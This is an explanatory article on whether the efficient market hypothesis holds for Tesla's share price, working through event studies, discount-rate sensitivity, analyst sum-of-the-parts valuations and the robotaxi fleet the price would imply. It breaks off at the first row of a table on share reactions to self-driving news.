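# The efficient market hypothesis and the share prices of companies valued on AI expectations

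## What does the efficient market hypothesis say about companies whose profits lie in the future?

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that share prices already reflect available information, so that nobody can use that information to earn more than a fair return for the risk taken. Economists have tested it since the 1960s, mostly on companies with a record of profits. Several very large companies now get much of their stock market value from artificial intelligence products that earn little so far. Tesla, Elon Musk's electric car company, is the clearest example.

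Cars still bring in most of Tesla's revenue, $20.56 billion of $28.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Earnings were 22 cents a share, down from 39 cents a year before. But investors are paying largely for robotaxis (driverless taxis), driving software and humanoid robots. Rides in the Cybercab, the car Tesla designed as a robotaxi, began only on September 3.

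Tesla's shares closed at $368.12 on December 7, 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Nvidia, Tesla sell-off deepens* (2026). Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists 3.95 billion shares in mid-October, so the company was worth about $1.46 trillion. At the third quarter's rate, Tesla would earn 88 cents per share in a year, which makes the price about 418 times annual earnings. The ratio depends on which earnings are used. Jadeja (2026), in *Tesla Stock Has a Huge Valuation*, an article on an investor site, gave 354 for the past year's earnings and 159 for expected earnings in mid-October, when the shares stood at $380.54. General Motors, with nearly twice Tesla's revenue, sold for 6 times expected earnings.

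A ratio of 400 does not by itself contradict the hypothesis. What would contradict it depends on how "available information" and "a fair return" are defined.

### Three forms of the claim, and the trouble with "fair"

Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, credit the hypothesis to the economists Paul Samuelson and Eugene Fama. Its usual statement comes from Fama's 1970 survey, *Efficient Capital Markets*, which divides the hypothesis into three forms according to what information prices are supposed to reflect.

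The weak form of the hypothesis says that share prices already reflect all the information in past prices. If so, nobody can profit from studying a chart of Tesla's past price, because any pattern that reliably came before a rise would attract buyers, and their buying would make the price rise sooner. The semi-strong form covers all public information, including filings, news, research papers, crash statistics and owners' videos of their cars driving themselves. The strong form adds private information, such as test results that only Tesla's engineers have seen. Hardly anyone defends the strong form as literally true, since insiders do make money on what they know. The argument about AI shares is almost entirely about the semi-strong form. Someone who reads a public paper on a new AI model, decides that it will raise a company's profits and buys the shares the next morning is betting that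 the semi-strong form is false.

Whether such a person has won the bet depends on what return was fair, and nobody can observe a fair return. Researchers have to calculate it from a model. The standard starting point is the capital asset pricing model, in which investors require the return on safe government debt plus a premium for risk:

fair return = safe return + β × (market return − safe return)

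Beta (β) measures how strongly a share moves with the market. Suppose that safe debt returns 4% a year, the market returns 9%, and a group of AI shares has returned 14% a year for a decade. If their beta is 1, the fair return was 9% and their holders earned 5 percentage points a year more than that, which looks like a failure of efficiency. If their beta is 2, the fair return was 4 + 2 × 5 = 14%, which is what the shares earned. If investors also worry about a risk that beta doesn't measure, neither calculation settles whether the market was efficient. This is called the joint hypothesis problem. Any test of efficiency also tests an assumed model of fair returns, so a failure could be due to either. In his 1991 follow-up survey, Fama considered this a more serious obstacle to testing efficiency than trading costs.

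The problem is much worse over long periods than short ones. Over a single day, the gap between a fair return of 8% a year and one of 12% is less than two hundredths of a percentage point. Over ten years, $1 grows to $2.16 at 8% and $3.11 at 12%. A researcher studying one-day reactions to news therefore needs to worry much less about the model of fair returns than one who finds that AI shares earned too much over a decade.

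Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in a 1980 paper, *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, that the hypothesis cannot be exactly true. If prices reflected all information, an investor who paid for research would do no better than one who simply looked up the price, so nobody would pay for research. But then no information would get into prices, and research would become profitable again. In their model, prices settle at a point where they reflect only some of the information. Some traders buy information, others infer what they can from the price, and random buying and selling hides just enough of the information for the informed traders to recover their costs.

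A fund that manages $200 million and spends $2 million a year on engineers who can judge driving software has to beat an uninformed investor by 1% a year to break even. A gain of that size is consistent with any sensible version of the hypothesis. The same model implies that prices carry less information where information costs more, and it is expensive to work out whether a machine learning result will ever become a profitable product.

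### Beating a price and knowing a value

People often confuse the claim that nobody can beat the market with the claim that a share's price equals its true value. If prices always equalled true value, nobody could beat the market except by luck. But even if nobody can beat the market, prices may still differ from true value.

Daily Maverick's *Elon Musk's Tesla is the exception that actually does prove the rule* moves from the claim that Tesla's share price was hard to beat to the claim that it was right. The newspaper column dates from a time when Tesla had a market value of about $770 billion and sold for about 53 times earnings. Investors had once shorted Tesla more than any other major company, which means they borrowed its shares and sold them in the hope of buying them back for less. Famous short sellers such as Jim Chanos and David Einhorn lost heavily, and the columnist concludes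 that the market is wiser than its critics allow. Their losses show that the price was hard to beat, but they would have lost the same money if Tesla had been worth half its price and other buyers had gone on to pay still more. The columnist also mentions that the shares fell soon after the short sellers gave up, to about 40% below their peak. That fall fits a price that was hard to beat at least as well as it fits one that was right.

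A share's price can be far from its true value even when tests find no predictable returns. If a share trades at twice its true value and the gap closes evenly over ten years, its holders lose about 7% a year compared with holders of a correctly priced share. But if the share's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, which is plausible for a volatile technology company, their ten-year average has a standard error of about 16 points, too large for a statistical test to reliably detect the loss. Lawrence Summers argued similarly in 1986 that the usual tests are so weak that failing to find predictable returns is little evidence that prices match values. Even a trader who knew the true value would face costs and risks in trading on it.

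The finance theorist Fischer Black took efficient markets seriously but allowed for large errors in price. In his 1985 presidential address to the American Finance Association, which Sornette and Cauwels quote, he called a market efficient if the price is "within a factor of two" of true value. By that standard, $368 is an efficient price for Tesla if the shares are really worth anything from $184 to $736. For the whole company, the range is about $0.73 trillion to $2.9 trillion, which leaves room for very different beliefs about what AI will do.

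### Why distant profits make a price sensitive

Black's margin sounds generous until one tries to calculate a true value. A share is worth the money it will eventually pay its holder, marked down for the wait and the risk:

P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

P is the price, D₁ is the payout that investors expect in the first year, D₂ the payout in the second, and so on. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which investors mark down future payouts to value them today. Each extra year divides a payout's present value by another 1 + r, so r matters most for the most distant payouts. A payout of $100 due in one year is worth $92.59 today at a discount rate of 8% and $94.34 at 6%, about 2% more. The same payout due in twenty years is worth $21.45 at 8% and $31.18 at 6%, about 45% more.

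If payouts grow at a constant rate g for ever, and g is below r, the long sum shrinks to a short formula:

P = D/(r − g)

Sornette and Cauwels work through a share with an expected dividend of 100, growth of 4% and a discount rate of 8%. It is worth 100/(0.08 − 0.04) = 2,500. Lowering the discount rate to 6% doubles the value to 5,000 without any change in what the company will earn. Raising growth from 4% to 6% instead has the same effect. US shares have returned about 7% a year after inflation over the long run, so one investor could reasonably use 6% and another 8%, and their valuations would differ by Black's full factor of two.

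The short formula does not work for Tesla, whose earnings of 88 cents a share are 0.24% of its $368 share price. Even if Tesla paid out all its earnings, r − g would have to equal 0.24 percentage points. With a discount rate of 8%, that means growth of almost 7.8% a year forever, which would eventually make the company larger than the world economy. Buyers must instead be expecting a period of very fast growth followed by ordinary growth, which puts most of the value in distant years and makes timing important. At 8%, delaying a product by two years cuts its present value by 14%, even if everyone remains certain that it will work and agrees on what it will earn.

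The hypothesis can therefore hold for such companies even when their prices move a lot on little news. Sornette and Cauwels accept it as a useful approximation in normal times, but argue that bubbles grow most easily where no well-defined value anchors the price. In a bubble, prices are well above what expected profits justify and are held up by the hope of selling to someone else for more.

### A company with one large bet

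An invented company makes the logic easier to follow. Its existing business is worth $50 a share. It is also developing an AI product that would add $500 a share if it works and nothing if it fails. Investors put the chance of success at 40%. Leaving aside any extra reward for risk, the price is

50 + 0.40 × 500 = $250

Four fifths of the $250 price depends on a product that does not exist yet. If a good test result leads investors to raise the probability of success from 40% to 50%, the price rises 20% to $300. If the product fails instead, the price falls 80% to $50. Neither move shows that $250 was an inefficient price, although newspapers would call the fall a burst bubble. Before the news, a buyer had a 40% chance of gaining $300 and a 60% chance of losing $200, so the expected gain equalled the expected loss.

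To show that the $250 price was inefficient, a critic would have to show that public evidence already supported a different probability, or find a long run of similar bets that paid off much more or less often than their prices implied. The second approach requires many companies. If twenty independent bets each have a 40% chance of success, eight will succeed on average, but anything from four to twelve is unremarkable. A true success rate of 25% would produce five successes on average, which is within that range.

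The example also shows that one cannot tell from the price alone how likely investors think the technology is to work. The $200 they are paying for the product is a probability multiplied by a value, and many pairs give that result. They may see a 40% chance of a $500 product, a 20% chance of a $1,000 product or an 80% chance of a $250 product. They think the technology will probably work only in the last case. Anyone who wants to treat the share price as a forecast of a capability also needs to estimate what the capability would be worth to this company, given the effects of competitors and regulators.

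A change in the discount rate can look like a change in the forecast. Suppose the $500 is today's value of a single payment ten years away, discounted at 8%. If the rate falls to 7%, the same payment is worth $549 today and the share price rises to about $269. Someone who still used $500 would wrongly infer that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of success from 40% to 44%. The inferred probability will be too low if investors want extra return for a risk they cannot diversify away, because they will then pay less than $250 for the share even though they believe the chance of success is 40%.

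### Measuring the response to news

Because the level of a share price is hard to interpret, many researchers study how it changes instead. An event study measures how a share moved around a piece of news, after subtracting the move expected given how the whole market moved. A 1969 study of 940 stock splits by Fama, Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll became the model for later ones.

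The researcher begins with a stretch of ordinary trading before the news, often 120 to 250 days, and fits a straight line between the share's daily return R and the market's daily return M:

R = α + β × M + e

This is the market model. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move, beta is the same sensitivity as before, and e is what is left over each day. The abnormal return on the day of the news is the actual return minus the line's prediction, or R − (α + β × M). It is the part of the share's return that the market's movement does not explain. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

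On December 7, 2026, for example, Tesla ended merger talks with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Tesla's shares fell 10.36% that day, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.02%, Xinhua reported. With alpha set to zero, the abnormal return is −9.3% if beta is 1 and −8.3% if beta is 2, so the choice of beta hardly matters for a move this large.

Researchers then test whether the move could be chance by comparing it with the stock's abnormal returns on ordinary days. If those have a standard deviation of, say, 3 percentage points, an abnormal return of more than about 5.9 points in either direction occurs by chance less than one time in twenty, and researchers conventionally call it statistically significant. The standard deviation of a cumulative abnormal return grows with the square root of the number of days, so a five-day return has to pass about 13 points. Averaging across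 events reduces the noise, so with 25 similar events the one-day threshold falls to about 1.2 points.

These thresholds limit which price reactions can be detected. For the invented company at $250, a move of 5.9% is about $15, which corresponds to a rise of 3 percentage points in the product's chance of success. If a demonstration raised investors' estimate of that chance from 40% to 42%, the effect would be too small to detect in a single day's price move. So when a share shows no detectable reaction to an AI result, investors may have ignored the result, or they may have taken it in and thought it mattered a little.

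A significant price reaction to news is also consistent with efficiency. If the semi-strong form holds, the price should jump promptly and then show no further abnormal return that a trader could have predicted. The semi-strong form is in doubt if shares, on average over many events, keep drifting in the same direction for weeks after the news. Fama and colleagues found no such drift after stock splits.

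Event studies can give a misleading measure of how news affected a share price if investors expected the news, if it leaked, or if other news arrived on the same day.

**Expected news.** Let C be the value of the existing business, V the value that the product would add, and p the probability that investors already give to success. The price before the news is C + pV. If the news confirms success, the price becomes C + V, so it rises by

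(C + V) − (C + pV) = (1 − p) × V

Investors had already paid for the other part, pV. If the product fails, the price falls by pV. For the invented company, with C at $50 and V at $500, the reactions look like this:

| Probability before the news | Price before | Change on success | Change on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | +$450 (+450%) | −$50 (−50%) |
| 40% | $250 | +$300 (+120%) | −$200 (−80%) |
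| 50% | $300 | +$250 (+83%) | −$250 (−83%) |
| 90% | $500 | +$50 (+10%) | −$450 (−90%) |

The product is worth $500 in every row, but its success raises the price by as little as $50 or as much as $450. A small rise on the day of a breakthrough can therefore mean either that the product is worth little or that investors already largely expected the breakthrough. Calculating the product's value requires dividing the dollar rise by 1 − p, with p estimated from something other than the price rise.

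The SpaceX merger had been an expected event of this kind. Four days before the collapse, Sriram and Roy (2026) reported in *Tesla shareholders set to meet as SpaceX merger talks loom* that several Wall Street analysts thought only the merger's timing was in doubt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* that investors had been bidding up Tesla's shares because they expected the merger. Tesla's share price in early December therefore partly reflected the expected merger, as well as the car and AI businesses.

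The share price alone does not show how likely investors thought the merger was, because the implied probability depends on the deal price they expected. An abnormal fall of 9.3% from the previous close of about $411 is roughly $38, which puts the shares at about $372 without the deal. The analyst Dan Ives, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, thought a deal would have had to value Tesla above $475 a share. If investors expected $475, the $38 they had paid for the prospect implies a probability of 38/103, or about 37%. If they expected only $425, it implies about 73%.

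If rumours of success reach traders a week before the invented company's announcement and raise the probability from 40% to 70%, the price climbs from $250 to $400 during that week and from $400 to $550 on the day of the announcement. A researcher who measures only that day's change finds half of the true effect. Takeovers often show this pattern. Arthur Keown and John Pinkerton found in 1981 that roughly half of the rise in the target company's shares came before the public announcement. Starting the measurement window earlier captures more of the leak but also more unrelated price movements, so an effect that was plain over one day can disappear over ten.

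Musk publicly backed the merger on October 20, and Tesla published quarterly results the next day. Xinhua reported that net profit had fallen 43%, while subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (FSD), the driving software that Tesla sells to car owners and also uses for its robotaxis, had risen 67%. Sriram and Roy put the rise in the shares since Musk's confirmation at nearly 14%. The price alone doesn't show how much of that rise was due to the merger and how much to the software.

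On December 7, too, other events could have moved Tesla's shares. A sell-off in AI shares was in its second session, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, fell 5.72%. The S&P 500 fell much less, so subtracting the index's fall removes very little of the effect of whatever was pulling AI shares down together. Subtracting Nvidia's fall instead shrinks Tesla's abnormal return from 9.3 points to 4.6, below the 5.9 that counted as significant. But Nvidia is also a poor benchmark, because it had its own problems that week over a delayed financial report. The timing is better evidence for the merger explanation, since Tesla was down more than 11% that morning, after the announcement.

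## How much of Tesla's share price rests on robotaxis, software and robots?

A Tesla share is a claim on all of the company's businesses, so nobody can observe how much of its price comes from each one. Analysts estimate the split with a sum-of-the-parts valuation, valuing each business separately and adding the results.

In December 2025 the investment bank Morgan Stanley valued Tesla's cars at $55 a share, its energy business (mostly large batteries) at $40, software and network services such as FSD subscriptions at $145, robotaxis at $125 and humanoid robots at $60. The total of $425 was the bank's price target, the price it expected the shares to reach in about twelve months. Software, robotaxis and robots made up $330 of it, or 78%.

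### How the sum is built

The bank starts by forecasting sales in a distant year. The investment newsletter sellside reproduced the inputs of the July 2024 version in an article titled *Morgan Stanley*. In that version, the bank forecast that Tesla would sell 6.1 million cars in 2030 and keep 18.4% of the revenue from them as EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, a rough measure of cash profit). It multiplied that profit by 13 to estimate what the whole car business would be worth in 2030, because the business would keep earning after that year. Then it discounted the result to 2024 at 9% a year and divided it by the number of shares, about 3.6 billion.

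For each $100 billion of car revenue in 2030, these steps give

$100 billion × 0.184 × 13 ÷ 1.09⁶ ÷ 3.6 billion ≈ $40 a share

before counting any profit or investment in the years up to 2030. The bank's figure for the whole car business was $67. Because the steps are multiplications, errors compound. If sales, margin and multiple are each 20% too high, the value is 73% too high.

The bank also multiplies the value of some products by their chance of success. In 2024 it halved the value of network services to $100, and since December 2025 it has halved the value of robots instead. The $60 for robots is therefore half of the $120 they would be worth if they succeeded. The bank accounts for its doubts about robotaxis mainly in the size of the fleet it forecasts. Its bad and good cases for the whole company were $145 and $860 in December 2025, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets price target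 boost, but it’s not all sunshine and rainbows*. The bad case gave robots no value and assumed that regulators would slow the robotaxis.

### Do the targets inform the price or follow it?

A dash in this table means that news reports of the target did not include that part.

| Date | Share price | Target | Cars | Energy | Software and network services | Robotaxis | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
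| July 2024 | about $231 | $310 | $67 | $36 | $100 | $61 | none |
| December 2025 | about $441 | $425 | $55 | $40 | $145 | $125 | $60 |
| April 2026 | $375–380 | $415 | $45 | – | – | – | – |
| Mid-July 2026 | $391 | $417 | $47 | $40 | $146 | $125 | $60 |
| July 23, 2026 | about $320 | $400 | – | – | – | – | – |
| October 16, 2026 | $362 | $400 | $44 | $35 | $145 | $120 | $56 |
| October 22, 2026 | $368 (October 19) | $410 | $45 | $40 | $147 | $123 | $55 |
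| December 4, 2026 | about $411 | $440 | – | – | – | – | – |

The 2024 target also included $40 for supplying other companies and $5 for insurance. Some rows add up to a dollar more or less than their total because of rounding.

From December 2025 to July 23, 2026, Tesla's shares fell 27%, while Morgan Stanley lowered its price target by only 6%. The target was $415 in April (Miami Herald, *Morgan Stanley says Tesla stock upside looks limited after earnings*, 2026) and $417 in mid-July (Zhitongcaijing, *Car delivery is the foundation, and physical AI is the engine*). After Tesla published weak second-quarter results, the bank cut its target to $400 on July 23 (中金在线, *大摩：将特斯拉目标价下调至400美元*, 2026), and the shares fell 15% the same day (Henson, *Tesla Stock Fell 15% Thursday. Here's What Could Drive It Through 2026*, 2026). A $17 cut in one bank's target can't explain a fall of more than $50 in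 the share price, and it is more likely that the weak results moved both.

The target's closeness to the price is also unsurprising, because Morgan Stanley rates Tesla "equal-weight", meaning that it expects roughly the same return as on the other shares its analyst covers. If investors require 9% a year, a share correctly priced at $362 should reach about $395 in twelve months. The bank's target at that price was $400, according to a report by the Chinese finance site 金融界, *大摩：Robotaxi贡献特斯拉(TSLA.US)目标价120美元/股 Roadster凸显与SpaceX技术协同潜力* (2026). The bank was therefore close to saying that the market had the price about right.

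Other firms have moved their estimates towards the share price. JPMorgan, which had long valued Tesla mainly on its car profits, kept a target of $145 until June 2026. A new analyst then raised it to $475 and included robotaxis and robots in the valuation, according to 卜 in *看空多年后转向！摩根大通上调特斯拉评级*. Tesla's shares rose only slightly in premarket trading. If investors had been learning from JPMorgan's targets, the price should have moved more after the target tripled. The research firm Morningstar raised its estimate of Tesla's fair value from $300 to $400 after the January 2026 results, and the shares still stood about 10% above the new estimate, according to its *After Earnings, Is Tesla Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?* (2026).

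At least one case points the other way. In March 2021 the fund company ARK Invest published a forecast that Tesla's shares would more than quadruple by 2025. The shares were up 6.2% by midday on the next trading day, and Tully (2021), in *TSLA at $3,000?*, attributed the rise to the forecast. But that was a single morning, and ARK was unusually influential at the time. Overall, the targets look like weak independent evidence about what Tesla is worth. They are more useful for showing what someone would have to assume to find the price reasonable.

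Those assumptions have changed more than the totals have. In 2024 Morgan Stanley forecast about 158,000 robotaxis in 2030 and valued the business at $61 a share. By July 2026 it forecast only 30,000 in 2030 but valued the business at $125 a share. A different analyst had taken over, and in his October model he forecast about 5 million vehicles in 2040. Most of the value now comes from forecasts for later years, which nobody can check soon.

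Actual operations have had little effect on the robotaxi part of Morgan Stanley's price target. Tesla's robotaxis drove about 44,000 autonomous miles a week in early July and about 558,000 in October, according to the bank's estimates in 金融界's *大摩看好特斯拉(TSLA.US)自动驾驶业务加速扩张 上调目标价至410美元* (2026). Over the same months, the robotaxi part of the target went from $125 to $123. The bank may have already expected that growth, or it may learn little about a fleet of 5 million cars from a few hundred.

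### Why ARK's share for robotaxis is so much larger

ARK, the investment firm run by Cathie Wood, owns Tesla shares in its funds and uses a simulation to estimate their future price. *ARK's Expected Value For Tesla In 2029* (Keeney, Korus and Maguire, 2024) gave each of 45 inputs a range of possible values. A computer drew one value from each range, calculated a share price for 2029, and repeated this a million times. The average was $2,600. A quarter of the runs came out below about $2,000 and a quarter above about $3,100.

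Nearly 90% of Tesla's value in ARK's model came from robotaxis. ARK saw a negligible chance that Tesla would fail to launch a robotaxi service within five years. Without robotaxis, the model's share price for 2029 would be about $350. Tesla's shares traded at $170 when ARK published the model.

ARK released a new model on October 19, 2026, with 32 inputs. Its average Tesla share price for 2031 is $4,400, and robotaxis account for 80% of the company's enterprise value that year, according to EconoTimes' *ARK Invest Assigns 80% of Tesla's 2031 Enterprise Value to Robotaxis* (2026). The lower and upper cases are $3,300 and $5,000, according to 金融界's *方舟预测特斯拉(TSLA.US) 2031 年涨 1100%，五年内或合并 SpaceX(SPCX.US)* (2026). In the model, Tesla has deployed 8.1 million robotaxis by 2031 and earns $753 billion a year from rides after paying its partners.

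The robot part of ARK's forecast is hard to follow. ARK expects Tesla to have sold one million robots to outside buyers by 2031 and to take in about $212 billion from robots. Even if Tesla sold all one million in 2031, the revenue would come to $212,000 per robot, unless it includes continuing fees.

The investment bank William Blair has attributed over 70% of Tesla's value to autonomy. Morningstar says that most of its valuation of $400 per share comes from driving software, robotaxis and robots, but gives no percentage. Teslarati reported that Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research had a target of $25.28 early in 2026, when the shares closed at $431.40. His target is lower than Morgan Stanley's valuation of the car business alone.

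Much of the disagreement between ARK and Morgan Stanley comes from how they categorize Tesla's products. In Morgan Stanley's October 22 valuation, robotaxis made up only 30% of the total, and software and network services, mainly FSD subscriptions, made up another 36%. The combined 66% is close to William Blair's figure for autonomy. The two categories may soon become harder to separate, because Tesla hopes to let some private owners add their cars to the robotaxi network from the second quarter of 2027. An analyst could count a ride in such a car under either category.

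The valuation date matters less. ARK's 80% is a share of Tesla's value in 2031, while Morgan Stanley's percentages refer to a price about a year ahead. If investors require a return of 15% a year on robotaxis and 9% on everything else, and neither part pays anything out before 2031, ARK's 80% share in 2031 is equivalent to about 75% of Tesla's value today.

Probabilities matter a lot. ARK's own figures of $2,600 with robotaxis and $350 without them can be mixed in any proportion:

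| Chance that robotaxis fail | Average price in 2029 | Share due to robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| about 0% | $2,600 | 87% |
| 50% | $1,475 | 76% |
| 90% | $575 | 39% |

ARK's $350 also shows how far its valuation of Tesla's other businesses was from the market's. Discounted at 9% a year from the end of 2029, $350 was worth about $218 in June 2024, when the shares cost $170. Investors probably thought the cars were worth much less than ARK did, or wanted a higher return, since otherwise the share price would imply that robotaxis had a negative value.

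### How ARK's earlier forecasts turned out

ARK's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be compared with actual prices. Tesla split each share into three in August 2022, so earlier forecasts must be divided by three. Before that adjustment, ARK's average forecast was $3,000 for 2025, as Tully reported, and $4,600 for 2026, according to Tesmanian's *ARK Invest Sets TSLA 2026 PT at $4,600, $5,800 Bull Case*.

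| | 2021 forecast for 2025 | 2022 forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case (25% chance of less) | $500 | $967 |
| Central forecast | $1,000 | $1,533 |
| Upper case (25% chance of more) | $1,333 | $1,933 |
| Actual price | about $450 (end of 2025) | $368 (December 7, 2026) |

Both prices ended up below ARK's lower case. Tesla narrowly missed the lower case in the 2021 forecast, with a record close of $489.88 on December 16, 2025, according to Morningstar's *Tesla Up Nearly 13%, on Pace for Largest Percent Increase* (2026). It is missing the one in the 2022 forecast by much more, as its shares would have to rise to 2.6 times their December 7 price by the end of the month to reach it.

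Assuming that the price would not change would have been more accurate than ARK's forecast both times. Adjusted for the split, Tesla traded at about $233 just after the 2021 forecast and about $328 at the time of the 2022 one. The first figure was too low by a factor of 1.9, while ARK's forecast was too high by a factor of 2.2. The second was within about 11% of the actual price.

ARK's forecasts for revenue and EBITDA were further off than its forecast for the share price. It had forecast revenue of $507 billion and EBITDA of $176 billion for 2025. The actual figures, which EconoTimes gives as the starting point of the new model, were $95 billion and $15 billion. EBITDA therefore reached less than 9% of the forecast, while the share price reached 45%. The difference arose because investors at the end of 2025 were paying roughly five times as much for each dollar of EBITDA as ARK had assumed.

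Some of ARK's forecasts have come true. In 2018 it predicted that Tesla's shares would reach $4,000 by 2023, and they did so in January 2021, after adjusting for an earlier split, according to Daniel (2024), in *Cathie Wood’s ARK Invest predicts Tesla stock will surge 1,350%*. In 2024 ARK predicted a robotaxi launch within two years, and by Tesla's second-quarter call in July 2026 the company had driven more than 380,000 miles of robotaxi service without a human supervisor, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Cathie Wood's ARK Now Sees Tesla at $4,400 a Share by 2031*.

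The size of the 2026 miss suggests that ARK's ranges are too narrow, although two misses over overlapping years are weak evidence, and even a well-calibrated forecaster should see results below the lower case a quarter of the time. The simulation covers only the outcomes that ARK's analysts consider plausible. If they give almost no weight to a very slow rollout, running the simulation more times won't correct that.

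### How many robotaxis would justify the price?

A reverse valuation starts from the market price and works out what future profits would justify it. Morgan Stanley's latest published split assigns $85 a share to cars and energy, which leaves $283 of Tesla's December 7 price. Across 3.95 billion shares, that is about $1.12 trillion. The first calculation assumes that robotaxis have to justify all of it.

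The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Investors require 9% a year.
- Robotaxis earn just enough before the end of 2040 to pay for building the fleet, and Tesla issues no new shares.
- At the end of 2040 the business is worth 20 times its yearly profit after tax.
- Each robotaxi drives 50,000 paid miles a year at $1.33 a mile, which is Morgan Stanley's figure for 2040.
- Tesla keeps 20% of that revenue after all costs and taxes.

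At 9% a year, $1.12 trillion today has to grow to $3.74 trillion by the end of 2040. To be worth that much at 20 times its profit, the business must then earn about $187 billion a year. Each robotaxi earns 50,000 × $1.33 × 0.20 = $13,300 a year, so Tesla needs about 14 million of them.

That is nearly three times the fleet Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2040. The cars would drive about 700 billion paid miles a year, roughly a fifth of the miles Americans now drive. To reach that total from October's weekly mileage, Tesla would have to double its mileage slightly more than once a year for fourteen years.

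The answer is very sensitive to the margin and the fare. This table gives the required fleet in millions:

| Revenue per mile | 10% margin | 20% margin | 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 37 | 19 | 9 |
| $1.33 | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| $1.80 | 21 | 10 | 5 |

The number of vehicles needed also depends on the discount rate, which is the return investors require. With the original fare and margin, it is about 11 million at 7% and about 20 million at 12%.

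But software and robots may account for part of the $283. If they are worth the $202 that Morgan Stanley gives them, robotaxis need to be worth only $81, which requires a fleet of about 4 million. By the same arithmetic, the bank's own $123 valuation of robotaxis requires about 6 million vehicles, not far from its figure of 5 million. The same share price is therefore consistent with a fleet of 4 million or 14 million, depending on how much investors think software and robots are worth.

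### Why the price alone cannot settle the split

These fleet sizes are also averages across the cases where robotaxis succeed and where they fail. If investors think robotaxis have a 40% chance of working and will otherwise be worth nothing, an average of 14 million means a fleet of 35 million if they work. With an 80% chance, it means about 18 million.

The $200 that investors paid for the invented company's AI product was ambiguous in the same way. But the three beliefs that fit it predict different reactions to news:

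| Belief | Price change if the chance rises by 10 points | Price change on success | Price change on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of $500 | +$50 | +$300 | −$200 |
| 20% chance of $1,000 | +$100 | +$800 | −$200 |
| 80% chance of $250 | +$25 | +$50 | −$200 |

A failure would not show which belief investors had held, since the shares lose $200 each time. A success would show it, but by then nobody needs the forecast. To find out earlier, one needs evidence about the probability that doesn't come from the share price. If a reliable forecasting market put the chance at 40%, the product would have to be worth $200/0.40 = $500. A change in the outside forecast also helps. If the chance rises by 10 points and the shares rise by $50 because of it, the product is again worth $500. (How Tesla's shares actually react to self-driving news is a separate question.)

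Morgan Stanley's bad and good cases show the same difficulty. In July 2026 they were $137 and $841 a share, and the shares stood at $391. Ignoring discounting, if those were the only two possible outcomes, the price would imply a 36% chance of the good one. Using the analyst Dan Ives's target of $600 as the good outcome instead raises the implied chance to 55%, with no change in the share price.

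Option prices can provide some of the missing information. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose a call option on the invented company lets its holder buy a share for $400 once the product has succeeded or failed. Success would take the share to $550, $1,050 or $300 under the three beliefs. Ignoring interest and any reward for risk, the option is worth $60 under the first belief (a 40% chance of gaining $150), $130 under the second (a 20% chance of gaining $650) and nothing under the third. This method works less well for Tesla, because exchange-traded options generally expire within about three years, long before anyone knows whether millions of robotaxis will be profitable in 2040. Option prices also include a reward for risk.

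Outside forecasts are useful only if they are about the event that the value depends on. Tesla is much more likely to carry passengers without a driver in ten cities than to run 5 million profitable robotaxis, and only the second comes close to justifying the valuations above. ARK's correct prediction of a launch is therefore weak support for its $2,600 price target.

Evidence about safety mostly helps investors estimate the probability of success. Useful figures would include crashes per million miles without a supervisor, compared with human drivers and with Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on similar roads. Tesla's management said in October that software was the main limit on expansion and that regulation might be later. A steady fall in crashes and interventions would therefore be better evidence of likely success than a launch in another city.

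Fares, costs per mile and paid trips per car mostly affect how much success would be worth. If Tesla's robotaxis worked perfectly in one city but competition pushed fares down to costs, investors would raise their estimate of the probability of success and lower their estimate of its value. The two changes might cancel out and leave the share price where it was, even though investors had learned a great deal.

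### When several products depend on one AI system

FSD and the robotaxis use the same driving software, and Tesla wants to use related AI for its robots, so these businesses are linked even though a sum of the parts can make them look like separate bets. If the software cannot become reliable enough without a human watching, the robotaxis fail, FSD subscriptions lose value, and the robot business probably does too.

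The addition is still valid, because the average value of several products together is the sum of their average values, even if they tend to succeed and fail together. But the risk depends on how closely their outcomes are linked. Morgan Stanley's October figures for software, robotaxis and robots add up to $325. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 50% chance of being worth twice its figure and is otherwise worth nothing. The average total is $325 whether or not the outcomes are linked, but the chance of losing all of it is one in eight if the three are independent and one in two if they all depend on one AI system.

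However, the individual figures are wrong if an analyst estimates each one without considering the others. Morgan Stanley expects 5 million robotaxis by 2040, and expects 80% of users to be paying for Tesla's network services by then, at an average of $240 a month. If rides become cheap enough, some people will stop owning cars, and Tesla will lose both car sales and subscriptions. Car sales could also help the robotaxi business, since driving data from customers' cars helps to improve the robotaxis. An analyst has to model these effects before adding up the parts.

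The products also share costs. Tesla expects about $20 billion of capital spending in 2026, including computing equipment. If an analyst charges all the cost of training AI to robotaxis, the robots look cheap to develop, and cancelling robotaxis appears to save money that Tesla would still have to spend on the robots. Splitting the cost equally is no better justified. How the analyst divides the cost doesn't change the total value calculated for Tesla, but it can change the value attributed to each product by many dollars a share.

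## Does Tesla's share price respond to news about its self-driving technology?

If most of Tesla's value depends on self-driving cars, evidence about how well they drive should move its share price. The price does respond to self-driving news, sometimes by more than 8% in a day, but the size of the response has had little to do with how much the news revealed about the technology.

The table gives the first trading day on which investors could react to each announcement. A dash means news reports gave no figure.

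| Trading day | News | Tesla | S&P 500 | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 8, 2024 | Musk promises to unveil a robotaxi in August | +4.9% | 0.0% | – | – |
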